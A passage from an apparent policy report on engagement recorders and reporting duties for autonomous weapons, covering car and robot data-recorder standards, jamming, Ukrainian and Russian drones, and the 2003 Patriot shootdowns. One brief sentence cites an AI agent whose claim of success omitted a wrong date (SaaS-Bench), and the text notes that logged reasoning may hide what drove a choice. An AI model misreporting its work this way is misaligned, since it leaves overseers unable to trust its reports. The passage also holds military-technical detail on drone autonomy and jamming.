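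UN Regulation 157 is a closer model because it covers a machine that has taken over from a person. It applies to automated lane keeping systems. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that these systems steer a car and control its speed for long periods on motorway-type roads without further commands from the driver. The regulation entered into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

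Under the regulation's 01 series of amendments, published by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, each such car must carry a "data storage system for automated driving". This must record, among other events:

- when the system starts, and when and how the driver turns it off or overrides it
- each demand that the driver take over, with the reason, such as a system failure or an absent driver
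- the start and end of emergency manoeuvres
- detected collisions and severe failures
- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input.

Each entry must include the type of event, the reason if one applies, the date, and the time to within one second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version present when the event occurred.

From this, an investigator could learn that the system was driving and began an emergency manoeuvre at a particular second, but not what it identified the obstacle as, because the required fields include no images or classifications. The omission fits the recorder's purpose, although that purpose seems to have narrowed. A slide in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), by the co-chair of the responsible UN working group, described data that could establish the cause of any crash. A 2022 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects vehicle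 regulations, gives the primary objective as monitoring overall safety and identifying when the automated system was in control. Anyone drafting a rule for weapons should first decide whether the record must establish causes, since that takes far more data.

One-second timestamps are also too coarse for a weapon. A diving drone can cover 50 metres in a second, and an abort order that arrived just before release could appear to have arrived just after it. Regulation 157 partly deals with this by requiring entries with the same timestamp to show their order.

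The regulation does not set how long data must be kept. The recorder overwrites the oldest entries first, subject to national and regional rules on availability. According to a footnote, a UN working party was considering treating 2,500 timestamps as equivalent to six months of use, or about 14 a day. Investigators must be able to read the data through a standard port, even after a crash of specified severity and without the car's main power supply. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, newer guidance will go into an annex of a planned regulation on automated driving systems, so anyone copying the field list should check for a later version.

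Car rules also protect drivers' privacy by leaving out details that a weapon's record needs. The regulation on crash recorders published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes location, date and time. An engagement record without them would be almost useless, because nobody could match it to a complaint from a village.

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of the flight recorder. They call it an ethical black box because they think it is irresponsible to deploy social robots, which interact directly with people, without one. A draft standard in a 2022 paper calls for one record about the robot, including the name and contact details of a responsible person; one record about the stored data; and a running series of operational records. The operational records can include motor commands and actual positions, sensor readings, camera images,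 human commands, and the robot's decisions with reasons.

Almost all of this operational data is optional. Apart from labels such as the record's size, date and time, the draft requires only a reading from the robot's own clock and a checksum, a number used to detect corrupted data. A robot could therefore comply without recording anything about its sensors or decisions. That flexibility helps a first draft fit many kinds of robot, but a weapons standard would have to make the fields for sensors and decisions compulsory.

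The draft's suggested timing would not suit weapons either. The draft proposes recording motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images every ten. A drone diving at 50 metres per second covers 500 metres between images, so it might store none during its final dive. The drone should store images when the software selects a target and when it commits to the attack, as well as at regular intervals.

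An error in the draft's example log shows why accurate timestamps matter. The human commands "Halt" and "Run" both carry the time 08:40:27.1, although "Run" sits between entries made 38 and 40 seconds past the minute. This is presumably a copying error, and it does no harm there. In an engagement record, the same error could make it look as if the weapon had ignored an abort order that actually arrived too late.

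The car and robot rules conflict over whether the recorder may affect the machine. Winfield and colleagues want data to flow strictly one way, from robot to recorder, so that the recorder can't disturb the robot. Regulation 157 allows the driving system to start only if its recorder works, and if the recorder later fails, the system must immediately ask the driver to take over. A weapon needs a rule like Regulation 157's, or it could attack without a record when its recorder is broken. The recorder only needs to send the weapon one status signal, and all other data can still flow one way.

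However, an autonomous weapon may have no equivalent of the driver. An attack drone whose recorder fails after launch can abandon its mission, but if a ship's gun stopped firing at incoming missiles because its recorder had failed, the crew could be killed. A sensible rule would let the gun keep firing and require the crew to log the failure themselves.

Under current guidance, developers of AI agents should log more than any of these recorders do: the agent's inputs, every software tool it uses, the results and its written reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Where several agents work together, the operator of the system that coordinates them has to keep their logs consistent. Similarly, if one drone found a target and another attacked it, each drone's record might be complete and still not explain the attack, so both records need a shared engagement number.

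### Replaying a decision and explaining it

In Winfield and colleagues' sample record, a small wheeled robot has eight infrared sensors. Six read 0.05, one reads 0.15 and one reads 0.23. The robot's logged decision is "obstacle detected", with a comment that it is turning left to avoid something on its right. A reader can see from the readings that the decision makes sense.

The lorry case is harder because a learned model turns the millions of numbers in an image into a few scores, using many more numbers that were learned from examples rather than written by hand. If the log contains only "missile launcher, 0.91", it restates the decision without giving a reason for it. Adding "fired because score exceeded 0.85" identifies the rule that released the weapon, but not what in the image produced the score.

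Investigators can learn more if the weapon stored the exact image that went into the model and its owner kept the exact version of the model. They can run that version on the image and check that it again gives a score of about 0.91. If it does, they can alter the image and see how the score changes. If the score drops to 0.30 when they cover the pipes but barely moves when they cover the cab, the wheels or the road, the pipes probably mattered. They should also try replacing the pipes with planks or sacks, because a blank patch is unusual and could itself affect the score. They can then run the same model on images from its other engagements and look for more lorries with pipes.

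A replay needs several things that an ordinary log leaves out:

- the image after any cropping or resizing, in the form in which the model received it
- the model file and the program around it, including thresholds
- anything the software carried over from earlier images, for instance if it had been tracking the lorry for a minute
- any random numbers it used
- the type of chip, because small differences in rounding can push a score near the threshold to the other side.

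The weapon should store its original score too. If the replay gives a different one, investigators know that they have not reproduced the decision.

This reconstructs what happened and gives good evidence about which parts of the image mattered, but it doesn't explain why training produced a model that mistakes pipes for missiles. The explanation is in documents kept at home. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) recommends that US national security agencies document where training and test data came from, how they tested a system, and when they must test it again for a new setting. Those documents might show that the training images contained no lorries loaded with pipes, or that nobody had tested the model in a region where such lorries are common.

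*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes recording the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the component that does its ethical reasoning, and claims that the sequence of states would show "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible if the governor follows rules that a person can read. In a learned model, the internal states are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, so even a complete record of them might not explain the decision.

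Horvitz and colleagues suggest logging the internal states that were important in reaching an action. With a learned model, nobody knows in advance which states those will be. Faithfully replaying the inputs can regenerate all the internal states, so a weapon with little memory should prioritize storing inputs.

The record should include any written reasoning the software produces. This reasoning can reveal an error that the final claim of success omits, such as the wrong date in *SaaS-Bench*. But the reasoning is also model output and may omit what drove the choice, so investigators should test it against a replay.

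Many decisions don't require a full explanation. A commander who learns that version 3.1 of the model classifies lorries carrying pipes as launchers with high confidence can immediately ground every drone that uses it. Finding out what went wrong in training might take months, and matters more to the manufacturer, who has to fix the model.

### Weapons that are cheap, destroyed or captured

Even a cheap munition probably has room for detailed records, despite the objection that it does not. An uncompressed colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes about 6.2 megabytes, so one minute at 30 images a second would fill 11 gigabytes. A designer can instead keep compressed video of a half-hour flight, at 5 megabits a second, and ten uncompressed images from the moments around the decision. Together they take about 1.2 gigabytes and fit easily on an ordinary memory card. A copy of the model can be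 kept at home, so the weapon needs to record only a short digital fingerprint that identifies the file.

A bigger difficulty is that the memory card may be next to a warhead. Crash-survivable memory can help when a weapon misses, fails to explode or falls into a river. Regulation 157 requires data to survive car crashes, a much lower standard than surviving an explosion. Stronger housing costs more and adds weight, which reduces the weapon's range or the size of its warhead. Even if the memory survives, it may lie in territory that the weapon's own side cannot search.

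The alternative is to send a copy before impact, if the weapon has a working link. Suppose the dive lasts ten seconds and the link carries one megabit a second. A 500-byte summary takes 0.004 seconds to send. A compressed image of 300 kilobytes takes 2.4 seconds, so up to four would get through. An uncompressed image would take about 50 seconds, too long to arrive before impact. The weapon should therefore send the summary first and then the compressed images, starting with the one taken closest to the time of the decision. However, an enemy may detect the transmission and locate the weapon or jam the signal.

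An enemy who finds an intact recorder may learn where the drone came from, which targets it seeks and what score triggers an attack. Horvitz and colleagues warn that access to audit trails can help an adversary work out how an algorithm behaves and exploit it. An enemy who knew that pipes raise the score could put them on decoys.

Encryption is the usual way to protect the records if the weapon is captured. With public-key encryption, the weapon carries a key that can only encrypt data, and the key that decrypts it stays at headquarters, so capturing the weapon isn't enough to read its stored records. That leaves little reason to have the weapon erase its records on capture, which would destroy evidence of unlawful attacks along with military secrets.

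If headquarters loses the key to an encrypted record, the record is useless. War crimes investigators may need the record years later, so an office outside the unit should hold a second copy of the key. Encrypting the record doesn't protect the recognition model. The weapon has to be able to run the model, so an enemy with enough skill may extract it from a captured drone, even one that kept no records.

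### A sample record

This is an invented record for the attack on the lorry. Jamming had cut the drone's link to its operator, but a second drone nearby could still receive its messages.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Engagement and trigger | No. 0117; start of final dive |
| Time | 14:11:31.20 UTC on the weapon's clock; recorder's clock 0.04 s behind |
| Position | Grid 4120 7755, accurate to 15 m; target 485 m away |
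| Software version | Control program 5.2; recognition model 3.1; both fingerprints match the approved files |
| Mission limits in force | Area K; 13:00 to 15:00 UTC; missile launchers only; one attack; no listed site within 500 m |
| Sensor data | Three compressed images sent; video and ten uncompressed images stored on board |
| Candidate targets and confidence scores | Vehicle A: launcher 0.91, lorry 0.06. Vehicle B: lorry 0.88, launcher 0.07 |
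| Rule that released the weapon | Rule 4: permitted type, score above 0.85 for two seconds, all mission limits met; nearest listed site 1,900 m away |
| Link status | Operator link down since 14:06:02; link to second drone working |
| Human inputs | Operator 22 loaded limits at 12:48:10 and activated weapon at 13:02:40; no later input received |
| Observed effect | Weapon: not observed; signal ended at 14:11:40.9. Second drone, 14:13: vehicle A burning. Patrol, next day: civilian lorry carrying pipes; on-board memory destroyed |

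The drone stayed within its limits, and its operator could not have stopped it during the last five and a half minutes. The low score for "lorry" suggests a confident recognition error. Investigators can replay only the compressed images because the originals were on the destroyed memory, so if model 3.1 now gives 0.88 instead of 0.91, they won't know whether compression caused the difference.

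## Getting the report through when communications fail

Jamming had cut off the drone in the sample record from its operator, but it could still send messages to a second drone. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep working when jammed, and partly because they can keep their radios off when a signal would reveal their position. The weapons that most need a reporting duty, because nobody is watching them, may therefore be the least able to report immediately.

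### Jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone can't pick out its operator's commands. Jamming in Ukraine has made thousands of drones crash early, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, and both armies now use software that can finish an attack without the operator.

The Molniya is a cheap, mass-produced Russian attack drone built from foam and plywood. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the operator locks onto a target in the video feed, and software on the drone then tracks it in the camera image. If the link drops, the drone completes the attack without further input. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone. Ukrainian pilots use similar guidance, and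 one says in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) that he could not otherwise have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

A person chose the target in these attacks, so a duty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover such drones. If the video cuts out before impact, their operators don't know what they hit, even though they know what they aimed at.

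The V2U, another Russian drone, can search for and select targets by itself, according to Ukrainian military intelligence cited in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile phone network. CSIS reports that those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Removing the communication link leaves the enemy nothing to jam, but it also prevents the drone from sending a report.

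On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone with no antenna killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the *New York Times*, an operator probably programmed the drone to fly to the station and its software chose the final target there, such as a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that the drone instead failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The public knows these details because Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage.

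The evidence for this account varies in strength. The missing antennas are a physical finding, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers photographed in recovered drones were its Jetson Orin modules. The claim that software chose the target is an inference from the missing antennas, the group's radio silence and the drone's code. Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war, say the code lists the types of object the drone could attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

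Manufacturers' claims deserve more doubt. After the Russian company ZALA Aero reported that its upgraded Lancet drones had hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked more like human steering than autonomous guidance. UNITED24 Media's *New AI-Guided Drone System Helps Ukraine Bypass Russian Jamming* uses one firm's publicity and job descriptions as evidence that the firm's software keeps drones on target through jamming. Before a government excuses a weapon from reporting on the basis of such a claim, it should ask for results from tests with the communications link cut.

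Jamming also need not stop a report. It works by drowning out a signal at the receiver, and the receiver for a report is at the operator's end, perhaps tens of kilometres from the jammer that is blocking the drone. Russian forces intercepted the video feed described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, which shows a Ukrainian drone continuing its attack after losing its signal. If the footage is what it appears to be, the drone was still transmitting pictures when it could no longer receive commands. (The enemy was also watching them, which is a good reason to encrypt reports.)

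Hills and buildings can be a worse obstacle, because a diving drone may drop out of the operator's line of sight in its last seconds. A second drone flying higher can relay the message. Ukrainian volunteers who examined a downed Russian drone found a network modem and a cheap camera instead of the reconnaissance optics they would have expected. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Discovered a Drone Likely to Serve as a Repeater* concludes that the drone was probably relaying signals for strike drones.

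### Radio silence

Even when a radio link works perfectly, its signal can reveal the weapon to an enemy who is listening. When Russia began using large numbers of Molniya drones without antennas, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) that "A UAV detector no longer saves you". An army whose drones can avoid detection this way won't readily accept a duty to make them transmit.

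However, a report reveals much less to an enemy than remote control does. Remote control usually needs the drone to send video for most of the flight, whereas a report needs one short transmission at the start of the final dive, when the drone only has to stay hidden for a few more seconds. The operator's equipment only has to receive, so it doesn't reveal its position. If the drone's radio can send but not receive, an enemy can't use it to take control of the drone. The drone can't receive an acknowledgement either, so it should send the report several times. The signal could also alert defenders to other drones in the group, although the explosion would do that a few seconds later.

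Some drones avoid both jamming and detection by trailing a glass fibre back to the operator. Beskrestnov says in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) that Russia is already testing a fibre-optic Molniya. Such a drone could send full video until impact, but the cable's weight reduces its payload and endurance. A working fibre also lets a person steer the drone all the way, which removes much of the reason to make it autonomous.

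### Slow links under water

Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a few metres, so underwater equipment communicates mainly by sound, which carries far less data. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a mine fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and listened for submarines. Once someone had activated it, the mine could detect and classify a hostile submarine and release a homing torpedo at it without further human involvement, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by former US deputy defense secretary Robert Work.

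Suppose a modern mine of this kind could send 2.4 kilobits a second. Thirty seconds of video at 2 megabits a second would take about seven hours to send, and a 300-kilobyte image would take 17 minutes. A 200-byte summary would take two-thirds of a second, plus about ten seconds for the sound to travel 15 kilometres. Two hundred bytes is enough for the time, position, software version, target type and confidence score.

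The same figures apply to a slow satellite link, so low bandwidth is rarely a good reason to send nothing. Under water, a better reason is that the sound of the transmission could reveal the minefield to other submarines. A designer could have the mine release a buoy that drifts for some hours before it surfaces and transmits by radio, which would protect the mine's position but delay the report.

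### Rules for reporting late or in part

A law can accept a delayed or incomplete report in several ways, and some suit weapons that others don't.

| Rule | Weapons that can comply | Weapons that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Report intent before the strike | Any weapon with a transmitter and a path to a receiver, including missiles and one-way drones | Drones built without a transmitter, such as the later V2Us |
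| Send a summary now and the full record later | Reusable aircraft and boats; guns on ships and bases | One-way munitions, unless a relay has stored the full record |
| Report at the first safe link | Reusable weapons that come back into range or to the surface | One-way munitions |
| Download on recovery | Reusable weapons that return, even with no transmitter | Munitions that explode; anything shot down |
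| Have a second sensor report the effect | Any weapon whose target an observer can see | Weapons that strike where no observer can go |

A report of intent is the only one of these that a one-way weapon such as Horowitz's missile can make itself, but it can't include the result. If the drone in Zaporizhzhia had reported its intent, it might have named a propane tank at a petrol station, but it hit the wall of an apartment building. Some reports will also come from drones that defenders then shoot down during their dive. Anyone who receives a report of intent should therefore log it as an attempted attack until somebody confirms what happened.

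If a reusable weapon has even a poor link, the best choice is to send a summary at once and the full record later. The summary lets a commander ground the weapon or send help the same day, and the images can wait for a faster connection. The law should also set a deadline for the full record, or units may treat the summary as all that is required.

Reporting at the first safe link suits an uncrewed submarine that can't transmit without revealing its position. But if the software decides when a link is safe, it can withhold reports as freely as under discretionary reporting. Before the mission, the commander should instead set a place or time for the report, such as on return to friendly waters or after 72 hours, whichever comes first.

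Download on recovery needs no radio. Russian engineers have built a reconnaissance version of the V2U with extra batteries in place of the warhead and a parachute for landing, so even a cheap drone can return with its memory. The report is delayed until the mission ends, and it is lost if the drone is lost. The enemy is more likely to recover a one-way munition than the state that launched it. Some of the drones launched at Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and Ukrainian experts could read the maps and code because the modules carried no encryption. Beskrestnov says that the Molniya intercepted there also had a circuit meant to destroy it when someone opened the cover. A state that fits such a circuit should not be able to count download on recovery as its means of reporting.

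If a one-way drone has no transmitter, the only option is for a second sensor to observe the strike. Russia already has drones that could do this. A reconnaissance model of the Molniya carries a Starlink satellite terminal that sends video from both its cameras, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence* (2025), and CSIS puts the cost of a Molniya with improved optics and satellite connectivity at about $5,000. Its video would show that a lorry was burning, but not that the attacking drone's software had scored it 0.91 for "missile launcher". The observing drone also has to be in the right place, which is easy if the attack is on one petrol station and hard if the weapon may choose any vehicle on 50 kilometres of road.

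### What silence means

When a drone goes silent, its operator can't tell whether it has attacked, crashed or run into jamming, or is still searching with its radio off as planned.

Suppose an army launches 100 one-way drones that transmit only when they attack. Sixty attack, and the other 40 crash or are brought down before attacking. If a third of the attack reports fail to get through, headquarters hears from 40 drones and nothing from the other 60, of which 20 attacked something. A commander who assumed that the silent drones had not attacked would be wrong about one in three of them.

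Regular status messages limit the area to search when contact is lost. A drone flying at 25 metres a second that last sent its position a minute ago must be within 1.5 kilometres of that point, an area of about 7 square kilometres. If its last message came 20 minutes ago, it could be anywhere in about 2,800 square kilometres, which is far too large an area to search for a damaged building or a burnt-out car.

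Status messages should also give the remaining fuel or battery life, so that headquarters can work out the latest time at which a silent drone could still have attacked. A running total of engagements is useful too. If the total is three and headquarters has received two reports, it knows to ask for the third. All this fits into perhaps 20 bytes, so it takes almost no bandwidth, but each message gives an enemy another chance to detect the drone. A commander might reasonably order a message every minute over friendly territory and every ten minutes beyond the front line, accepting a larger search area if contact is lost.

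### Stopping after a set time without contact

Status messages help people guess what a lost weapon did, but they don't limit what it can do next. A loss-of-link rule limits this by requiring the weapon to stop attacking or return once it has been out of contact for a set time.

The US directive on autonomous weapons has contained a related requirement since 2012. As CNAS explains, a weapon must complete its engagements within the time its commander and operator intended, or "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input". The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small US weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, could search 62 square miles (160 square kilometres) by itself. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong targets, especially on long searches over large areas.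 A data link would have let it request instructions, but would have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

A weapon needs a communications link to query an operator, but it can stop without one, using an onboard clock. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) lists limits on time and area among the ways to keep such weapons under human control, along with deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, the maker of one drone used in Ukraine claims that it can either return home or fly on through jamming until it regains satellite navigation. That claim concerns lost navigation, not lost contact with an operator, but it suggests that programming a drone to turn back isn't the obstacle.

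Requiring drones to turn back after a set time without contact could let an enemy stop them by jamming. Suppose the enemy jams a belt of land 10 kilometres deep, which a drone flying at 25 metres a second takes six minutes and 40 seconds to cross. If the limit is five minutes, no such drone will get through. With a limit of ten minutes they would cross, until the enemy doubled the depth of the belt. A one-way drone may not have the fuel to return, so it would have to disarm and crash, perhaps where the enemy can collect it. The rule would not affect a missile that flies for less than a minute.

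A narrower rule would stop fewer attacks. After the set time, the weapon could keep flying and finish an attack on a target that a person had already locked, but not choose a new one. Or the army could let it choose targets only inside a small area that a person had marked before launch. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target area and leave only the search there to software. He warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres alone could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or its own side's troops. A limit on area deals with that danger even when the enemy jams every signal.

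### Whether to bar weapons that cannot report

A one-way drone can't meet any of these rules if it has no transmitter and is sent where no other sensor can detect it. The law could exempt such a drone or bar it from some missions.

The argument for a ban is that nobody who uses such a weapon can learn from its mistakes. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May and launched them there in waves. The people who launched the drone that struck the apartment building received no message from it that could have led them to change anything before the next wave, although they could have read Ukrainian news reports. Knowing about the mistake might not have changed what they did, since CSIS finds that Russia has kept deploying autonomous drones despite civilian casualties. But a commander who wants to avoid repeating a mistake has to hear about it first.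 A simple transmitter also seems a modest requirement for a drone whose onboard computer costs a few hundred dollars.

The case against a reporting requirement best starts with Work's objection to constant supervision. He describes a US bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which picks out an armoured vehicle and attacks it within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators. He argues that if the law required real-time supervision of every weapon, with the power to switch it off, commanders might turn to less precise, unguided weapons and kill more civilians. Nobody proposes banning artillery shells for failing to send reports.

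His first point has less force against a reporting duty, because with one message from the dispenser giving the time and place of release, people would at least know where to look for all 40 attacks. The comparison with shells is weaker than it seems, because a gunner knows where the shell was aimed and roughly when it landed. As Boulanin and colleagues point out, the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know the specific target, time or place of the attack. The weapon's report would give the user that information.

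Still, the value of a report depends on where the weapon is. CAPTOR ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects where it operated, and friendly submarines knew to keep away from its minefields. A report from it would have had some military use but protected few civilians. In a city, a report could protect many more. A workable rule would therefore restrict missions, forbidding a weapon with no means of reporting from searching for targets where civilians are likely to be, unless the commander has assigned another sensor to watch the attack. This rule would allow CAPTOR and forbid the strike in Zaporizhzhia.

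The bar would hamper armies most on roads behind the front, where military lorries mix with civilian cars and defenders shoot down observation drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told the *New York Times* that Ukraine has tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. An army in that position could keep using such drones on those roads if it fitted them with a send-only radio, but it would have to accept that some signals would reveal drones to the enemy.

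## What people can still do once a report arrives

By the time anyone reads the sample record, the lorry has burned, but the people who receive the report can still stop further attacks, correct the weapon or its orders, send help to survivors and investigate whether anyone broke the law. An investigation can wait for months, but an order to stop is useful only if it reaches the weapon before the next attack.

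### Stopping the next attack

Suppose a reusable drone attacks a vehicle every two minutes, and its first attack is a mistake. The report takes five minutes to reach an officer, who takes three minutes to decide that the drone must stop. The order then takes another five minutes to reach the drone.

| Minutes after the first error | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The drone attacks the wrong vehicle |
| 2 and 4 | Second and third attacks |
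| 5 | The report reaches the officer |
| 6 and 8 | Fourth and fifth attacks |
| 8 | The officer sends the order to stop |
| 10 and 12 | Sixth and seventh attacks |
| 13 | The order reaches the drone |

The drone makes six more attacks after the first error. If its operator had limited it to three attacks in total, it would have stopped after minute 4, before the officer knew about the error.

Faster communications would help, but only partly. If the report arrived in ten seconds, the drone would still make four more attacks. If the order to stop also took ten seconds, the number would fall to one. The officer would have to decide within 100 seconds to prevent that attack too.

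How much harm the extra attacks do depends on why the first one went wrong. If the weapon errs at random in 5 per cent of its attacks, as in the earlier example of 200 engagements, six more attacks will include 0.3 errors on average. But if the software identifies every lorry carrying pipes as a missile launcher, and the drone has found a convoy from a builders' merchant, all six attacks could be errors. The officer can rarely tell in three minutes which kind of error occurred, so it is usually safer to stop the drone before looking for the cause, unless troops are relying on it for protection at that moment.

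Some weapons can't receive orders. If a drone has a send-only radio, for example, its report can affect only what people launch next. Although a one-way drone flies only once, other drones with the same software can repeat its mistake.

### Limits to set before activation

A report cannot prevent the attacks a weapon makes while the report is in transit, someone reads it and the order to stop comes back. People can limit those attacks only before they activate the weapon. A commander can estimate how many there could be from the weapon's highest rate of attack and the total delay. In the example, the estimate is six. If that is more than the commander will accept, the weapon needs a tighter limit.

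A cap on the number of attacks is the most direct limit. A time limit is less reliable, because the number of attacks still depends on how many targets the weapon finds. In five minutes, a weapon that attacks every two minutes can make three attacks, while one that attacks every 20 seconds can make 15. Limits on area and target type don't cap the number, but they make the weapon less likely to encounter a civilian vehicle it could mistake for a target.

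A cap on the number of attacks should apply to the combined total for all the weapons that share the same software. If 20 drones may each attack three times, they can make 60 attacks between them. Jamming may prevent the drones from counting one another's attacks, so the commander should divide the total among them before launch.

Another option is to require the weapon to pause after each attack. If the drone in the example had to wait 15 minutes, the officer could stop it before the second attack. An enemy might jam the order to stop, so the drone should stay paused until it receives permission to continue. A person would then decide whether the attacks go on, though not which vehicle the drone hits next. But the pause would also give a real missile launcher time to drive away, and it would make a ship's gun useless against a salvo of missiles.

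*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar argument about design. It says a military can do little to change the conditions for meaningful oversight once it has fielded a system, so developers should certify the system before the government awards a contract. For a weapon that attacks only once, such as Horowitz's missile, every limit on the attack has to be in place before launch.

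### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The figures in the example are imaginary, but in the two real cases described here, people supervising the US Army's Patriot air defence system had very little time to judge its classification of a target. Because people were supervising the system, the shootdowns are evidence about how people use a machine's information under pressure, not about what a weapon does when nobody is watching.

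Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, crews were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three people.

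The first of these aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew sent the electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

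The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. Programmers had based the criteria on the many types of these missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them as the aircraft began to descend. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

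The battery's crew lacked several sources of information that could have corrected the display. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery did not have the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and its crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic around them. The inquiry lists the battery's "autonomous operation" as a contributory factor, meaning that the unit was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself.

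Eleven days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their carrier. According to US Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. The operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Two interceptors were soon launched, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

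The matching reports were persuasive because they seemed to confirm one another. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, attributes the false missile track to electromagnetic interference between radars. If that is correct, the reports probably shared a cause. Reports from several autonomous weapons can also share a source of error. If two drones run the same recognition model, the second drone's report that a lorry is a missile launcher adds very little evidence to the first.

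Accounts differ on how the interceptors were launched. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, says that an officer at the battalion's command post only wanted to prepare for one. After the Tornado's loss, units had begun keeping their launchers on standby so that people could check again before Patriot fired. The officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18. Hawley doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged it.

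### Correcting the weapon and its orders

Commanders changed how they used Patriot after it shot down a Tornado, but their precaution failed within days. It depended on the officer remembering, in a hurry, how the launchers' status interacted with the firing mode. A change made in response to a report needs its own test, for example in a simulator with a crew who don't know what is coming.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that campaign. This correction was crude but effective, because it didn't rely on crews understanding the firing modes. It could have left troops exposed, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, but Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

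The Army had received warnings well before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified targets, but nobody with the power to fix the errors treated them as urgent. Hawley explained in 2007 that the findings didn't reach operators' training or procedures. He had written an unpublished paper in 1992 about the dangers of relying on the automatic mode. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

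The official inquiries led to changes. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended modifying the Tornado so that every kind of identification failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended more operator oversight and control of Patriot. It found that a largely automatic protocol was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq, where coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Hawley says that the Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

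The Board also noted that there was often too little data to establish exactly why things had gone wrong. A full engagement record from each battery could have helped, particularly for the F/A-18, where people still disagree about what the command centre ordered.

### How long people take to catch up

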